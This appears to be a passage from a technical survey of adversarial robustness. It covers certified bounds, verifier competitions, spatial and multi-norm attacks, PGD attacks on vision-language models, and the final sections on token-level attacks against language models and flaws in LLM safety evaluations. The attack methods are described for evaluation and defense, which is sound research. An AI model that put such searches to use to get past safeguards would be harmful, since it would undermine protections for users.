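Randomized smoothing gets a bound without analyzing the network's internals. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) credits Cohen and colleagues with establishing it as a way to certify robustness in the ℓ2 ball. The method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. The certificate applies to this majority vote rather than to the original network.

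Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class. An adversary who moves the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies. For a given p, the vote is most vulnerable if the boundary between the classes is a flat surface at right angles to δ. The probability of the winning class then falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ(v) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below v. This stays above one half, and the class keeps its majority, as long as the perturbation is shorter than

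$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. A radius of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 limit for CIFAR-10, requires p to be at least 0.977.

The evaluator doesn't know p exactly and has to use a lower confidence limit, which makes the bound looser. If all of 100 noisy copies get the same answer, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and the formula gives a radius of at most 0.38 whatever the true value of p. With 1,000 copies, the radius is at most 0.62. The formula also assumes the worst possible boundary, so a real network may be safe against much larger perturbations.

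The method is poorly suited to the ℓ∞ ball. To cover every change of up to 8/255 in each of 3,072 values, the ℓ2 radius has to be about 1.74. At σ = 0.25, a radius that large would require p to be within about two trillionths of 1. More noise lowers the required p but makes the images harder to classify.

### How far verification reaches

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for neural network verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. In 2026, tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven teams submitted tools and that α,β-CROWN came first. α,β-CROWN had also won every year from 2021 to 2024. It combines linear relaxations with branch and bound and can bound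 thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor.

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) reports that verifiers can check robustness to small perturbations for some networks with more than a million neurons, but that going beyond a few million is still a challenge. Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 26.8 gigabytes to bound a batch of inputs for a network with a single very wide hidden layer. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the memory each needed, but on deeper networks this kind of split made the bounds much looser.

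A certificate's reliability also depends on the software that produced it. Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but networks run in rounded arithmetic. Manino and colleagues give the example of x/(|x| + 1), which never falls as x rises in exact arithmetic but falls slightly just above x = 15 in single precision. They report that rounding differences are large enough to invalidate many proofs. Verifiers can also have ordinary bugs, and Talluri cites a benchmark that exposed some in three established tools.

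The competition organizers have tightened their checks for a related reason. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated a constraint, so one tool could prove a property while another submitted a counterexample to it, and both could be scored as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the input to satisfy its limits exactly and reran the network on it with fixed software. They still allowed a difference of 0.0001 in the outputs, but a counterexample that needed this tolerance could not overturn another tool's proof.

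On CIFAR-10, the gap between attack and proof depends heavily on the network. It was 0.31 points at 8/255 for the largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, but that network, built for provable robustness, misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images. Zimmermann and colleagues noted in 2022 that certified defenses did not yet match the robustness of adversarial training. The top network on RobustBench in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Without certificates for individual images, the true share of safe images could be anywhere from 0 to 73.71%.

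## Perturbations other than small pixel changes

A photograph tilted by ten degrees still shows the same thing, but most of its pixel values have changed, many by far more than 8/255. The usual norm balls exclude such images, although cameras often produce them. An evaluator can choose a perturbation set that includes them, but may need a different search method. PGD works well in pixel balls because the input can change in small steps, following the gradient usually leads to a high loss, and projection is easy. The gradient is a poor guide for rotated images, and text cannot be changed in small steps at all.

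### Rotations and translations

Three numbers describe a rotation combined with a shift: the angle θ and the horizontal and vertical shifts δu and δv. The pixel at position (u, v), measured from the center of the image, moves to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}$$

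Pixels rarely land exactly on the grid of the new image, so the software interpolates between neighbors. Interpolation makes the loss differentiable in the three numbers, so PGD can adjust them instead of the pixels.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, compared this attack with two searches that use no gradients. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 for ImageNet. PGD took 200 steps from a random start, each 1% of a parameter's range. The second search tried ten random transformations and kept the worst. The third tried every point on a grid of five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, or 775 transformations in all. On networks with ordinary training, they found these accuracies:

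| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random guesses did better than 200 gradient steps of PGD on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, PGD missed errors on about 60% of the test images. It missed even more on an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations, where PGD left accuracy at 81.23% and grid search reduced it to 1.20%. PGD did not lower the accuracy of an ImageNet network trained with random rotations and shifts, which was 65.96% on unaltered images and 66.05% under PGD.

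Plots of the loss against angle and shift suggest why. They show many local maxima with low loss, and PGD stops at the nearest one. On MNIST they also show wide flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network often do not form one continuous range, so an image might be misclassified at 8 and 20 degrees but not at 14. For small pixel changes, by contrast, Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD runs from different starting points ended at similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that local maxima are more of an obstacle when there are few dimensions. A plausible reason is that a search over thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that still raises the loss, while a search over three numbers has few directions to try.

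The small number of dimensions also makes a grid search practical. Trying all 775 transformations in the grid takes 775 forward passes, compared with 200 forward and 200 backward passes for PGD. Random guessing works because, for many images, a large share of the allowed transformations fool the network. If that share is 20%, ten random tries find at least one with probability 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Adversarial examples in a pixel ball are usually far too rare for random guessing to work.

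A grid search still gives only a lower bound on the adversarial risk, because it skips the transformations between its points. On CIFAR-10, the points are 2 degrees apart in rotation and 1.5 pixels apart in translation. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) also found that grid search was a stronger attack than gradient methods, and tried a finer grid of 7,500 transformations on some of its networks. The finer grid lowered accuracy only slightly more than the coarser one, which is good evidence that the coarser grid had missed little.

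The grid has to cover rotations and shifts together, because the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 66.17% under shifts alone and 24.71% under rotations alone, but 2.80% under both. Little of this drop comes from cutting off parts of the image. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border so that nothing was cut off, a network trained on such images was still only 6.55% accurate.

### Several perturbation sets at once

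Training a network on one kind of perturbation may not protect it against another, and can make it more vulnerable. Under the grid search, the MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations had an accuracy of 1.20%, compared with 26.02% for the ordinary network.

Different norms conflict in a similar way because their balls contain different images. The usual ℓ1 limit for CIFAR-10 is 12, so an adversary may change twelve color values from 0 to 1. Each of those changes far exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ limit, but the changes add up to about 96, eight times the ℓ1 limit.

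*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) proves that in one simple example no classifier can resist both kinds of perturbation. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature usually equals the label. Many weak features, say 10,000, each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for label +1 and −0.03 for label −1. Each weak feature alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sign of their sum is right 99.9% of the time.

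An ℓ∞ adversary with a limit of 0.06 can shift every weak feature to the other label's mean but can barely change the strong feature. An ℓ1 adversary with a limit of 2 can reverse the strong feature but hardly affects the sum of the weak ones. Inputs labeled +1 after the ℓ∞ attack have exactly the same distribution as inputs labeled −1 after the ℓ1 attack. In both groups, the strong feature is usually +1 and the weak features have a mean of −0.03, so any answer that is right for one group is wrong for the other. Every classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is therefore at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. Real images are more complicated, and Tramèr and Boneh do not claim that the conflict is unavoidable there.

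If the adversary may choose from several sets S_1 to S_n, the adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{union}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{k}\ \sup_{x'\in S_k(x)} L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big]$$

An image counts as robust to several perturbation sets only if it survives the attacks in every set, just as it must survive every attack when several are run on one set. *S2O* (2026) reports results for the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls and notes that accuracy on the union can never exceed the lowest accuracy for a single norm. Union accuracy can be much lower if the model fails on different images in each ball.

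Each perturbation set also needs a suitable search method. Under the ℓ1 norm, each steepest-ascent step changes only the value with the largest gradient, so 100 steps can alter at most 100 of an image's 3,072 values. Tramèr and Boneh's attack instead changes all the values with the largest gradients at each step, for example the top 1%, and skips those already at the limit of the valid range.

A network trained in one norm can also mask its gradients in another. Tramèr and Boneh found that an MNIST network trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 had learned to ignore pixels darker than about 0.3. Its first layer computes something like ReLU(x − 0.3), which is zero with zero slope for a black pixel. An ℓ2 attack can brighten a few pixels well beyond 0.3, but the gradient does not show that this would help. This probably explains why Square Attack found so many ℓ2 errors that PGD had missed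 on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. A network trained on gradient attacks in all three norms still masked its gradients, and gradient-free attacks reduced its accuracy to about 50%.

On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and Boneh limited perturbations to 4/255 in ℓ∞ norm and about 7.8 in ℓ1 norm. A network trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations had an accuracy of 71.0% against that type, but 16.4% when the attacker could use either type. Training on the worse of the two perturbations for each image raised accuracy against either type to 61.1%. A network that was as accurate against each type as one trained only on that type could have reached 66.2%.

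An adversary may also combine perturbations instead of choosing one type from a union. Tramèr and Boneh rotated and shifted images by a fraction of the allowed amount and used the rest of the budget for ℓ∞ noise. Compared with the union, this reduced accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Mixing ℓ1 and ℓ∞ noise reduced it only from 61.1% to 58.0%. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that such mixtures of norms are no stronger than the union for linear models, and networks are often close to linear near the data. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) also tests unions and combinations separately, with a grid for the spatial part and an adaptive version of AutoAttack for the noise.

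Recent evaluations show how little a score in one norm reveals about the others. The table gives accuracy for four of the CIFAR-10 networks that Scionis and colleagues attacked with their largest combination of attacks, at limits of 12, 0.5 and 8/255:

| Network | Trained on | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | ℓ∞ | 9.5% | 70.1% | 67.9% |
| Rade and colleagues | ℓ2 | 43.6% | 77.1% | 44.0% |
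| Jiang and colleagues | ℓ1 | 51.7% | 62.2% | 35.7% |
| Maini and colleagues | All three | 40.3% | 58.9% | 36.0% |

The first network has one of the highest ℓ∞ scores in the study, but its union accuracy is at most 9.5%. The ℓ2-trained network has a higher minimum than the one trained on all three norms. The networks also differ in design and training data, so this does not show that ℓ2 training is better.

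Union accuracy is still low on harder datasets. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialized networks, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, compared with 15.86% and 37.52% for the best earlier methods it tested. Results can be worse with a broader range of attacks. Talluri cites a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, covering 16 models, nine attacks and 20 attack strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

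### Images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question or instruction and produces text. The image is still a list of pixel values, so the attack can use the same perturbation set, gradient step and projection. Only the loss has to change, because the output is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of one of ten classes.

For an image x, a prompt p and a reference answer with tokens y_1 to y_T, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, give the usual loss:

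$$L(\theta; x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x, p)$$

This loss is the cross-entropy summed over the answer's tokens. If the model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.22 + 0.69 = 0.91. An untargeted attack raises the loss on the correct answer, and a targeted attack lowers the loss on text the attacker has chosen.

An attack can raise the loss without making the model's answer wrong. If the reference answer is "phone", for example, the attack might make the model answer "cell phone", which is also right. The evaluator therefore needs a separate rule for scoring the generated text, and the attack should account for several acceptable answers.

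Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked two models with openly available weights, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. They used 500 questions from VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photographs, and ran untargeted PGD with between 5 and 30 steps depending on the budget. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly:

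| ℓ∞ limit | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The figures only weakly support Fox and colleagues' conclusion that Llama may be more robust than LLaVA. They base it on accuracy falling by at most 10.4 percentage points for Llama and 36 for LLaVA. But Llama had far fewer correct answers to lose, probably because of a problem with the setup, since Meta reports 75.2% for it on the full dataset. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its correct answers and LLaVA about 10%.

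The attack also looks weak. Llama's accuracy rises between 8/255 and 128/255, although a larger limit should never help the model. Sampling noise could explain a rise of this size, but not why LLaVA still answers half the questions correctly at 255/255, which is effectively no limit. At 2/255, the five steps can move a pixel by only 2.5/255, too little to cross the allowed range, which is 4/255 wide. The scoring rule is also lenient, because it accepts any answer that contains a reference answer, so "not sure" could count as "no".

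A stronger attack lowers accuracy much further. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same dataset, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 2.9% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 4/255. They first ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD against several of the reference answers, in half precision to save time. They then attacked the images on which these attacks had failed in single precision, which is slower but makes the attack stronger, and added targeted runs. The two studies also differ in model size and scoring, but these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 2.9% and 80.4%. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with its original image encoder fails almost completely at 8/255.

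The number of steps can matter even more for targeted attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence and succeeded on every image at 2/255 with 10,000 steps. They report that 500 steps were much less effective.

Most of the weakness seems to lie in the image encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into features for the language model. When Schlarmann and colleagues replaced it with a version trained on attacked images, accuracy at 4/255 rose from 0.0% to 30.5%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell to 68.3%. Malik and colleagues found that randomly changing the image before the model processes it brought an ordinary model close to the robust ones. But their attacker did not know about these changes. An adaptive attack would average its gradient over them, as in the attacks on random resizing, so the result is weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

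### Text

The perturbation set is hard to define for text. Replacing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning, so limiting the number of changed words does not preserve meaning the way a small ε preserves what an image shows. The evaluator has to state which edits are allowed and check that they don't change the correct answer.

The search is also harder, because text is made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between "cat" and "dog". A language model converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers that can vary continuously, and the loss has a gradient with respect to that vector. But a small step along the gradient almost always leads to a vector that belongs to no token, and projecting to the nearest token often undoes the step. For example, if a token is at 0 on a line and its nearest neighbor is at 1, a step of 0.3 projects back to 0, and PGD never moves. A larger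 step can reach another token, but the gradient at the old token may not accurately predict the loss at the new one.

One option is to relax the problem by letting the attack use any vectors, whether or not they belong to tokens. Gradient steps then work much as they do for images. But the attack may find vectors that no text produces, so its successes do not give a lower bound on the risk from users who can only type. Those successes do matter if the attacker can run the model and feed vectors into it directly.

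The alternative is to search over real substitutions, using the gradient at most to suggest candidates and running the model to check them. A 20-token passage with a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible versions, and there are a million ways to substitute a single token. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) count 256,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes per prompt for one widely used search at its default settings, in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. Another method they examined takes less compute but still needs about 60,000 forward passes.

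A search over tokens can return an input that no user can type. The vocabulary includes special tokens that mark the structure of a conversation, which chat software normally adds itself. Some token sequences also change when the program converts them to text and back to tokens. Beyer and colleagues found that popular attack programs often fail to exclude such inputs. They recommend storing every candidate as text, exactly as a user would enter it.

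Because of high costs, researchers often test attacks on only 100 to 500 prompts, and sometimes on only 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. Small differences in setup add to the uncertainty. When Beyer and colleagues ran the same attack on the same model with several reasonable choices of message format, numerical precision and token filter, its success rate ranged from 71% to 85%.

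Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can give an acceptable answer on one run and a bad one on the next. If an input produces a bad answer 5% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 runs is 92%. Evaluators who try each input once will therefore report very different success rates from those who try it 50 times, even for the same model. Beyer and colleagues write that published evaluations often confuse single-trial and many-trial results.

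A classifier's errors are easy to confirm, but for free text, evaluators usually use another language model to judge whether an answer counts as a failure, and this judge makes mistakes. The more inputs an attack tries, the more likely a false success becomes. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers and its mistakes are independent, an attack that tries 100 inputs has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The measured risk can then be higher than the true adversarial risk, which cannot happen when every success is checked exactly. People therefore need to check at least a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

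A weak search causes the opposite error, as it does for images. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that defenses for language models had been overrated because their developers had tested them against fixed or weak attacks.
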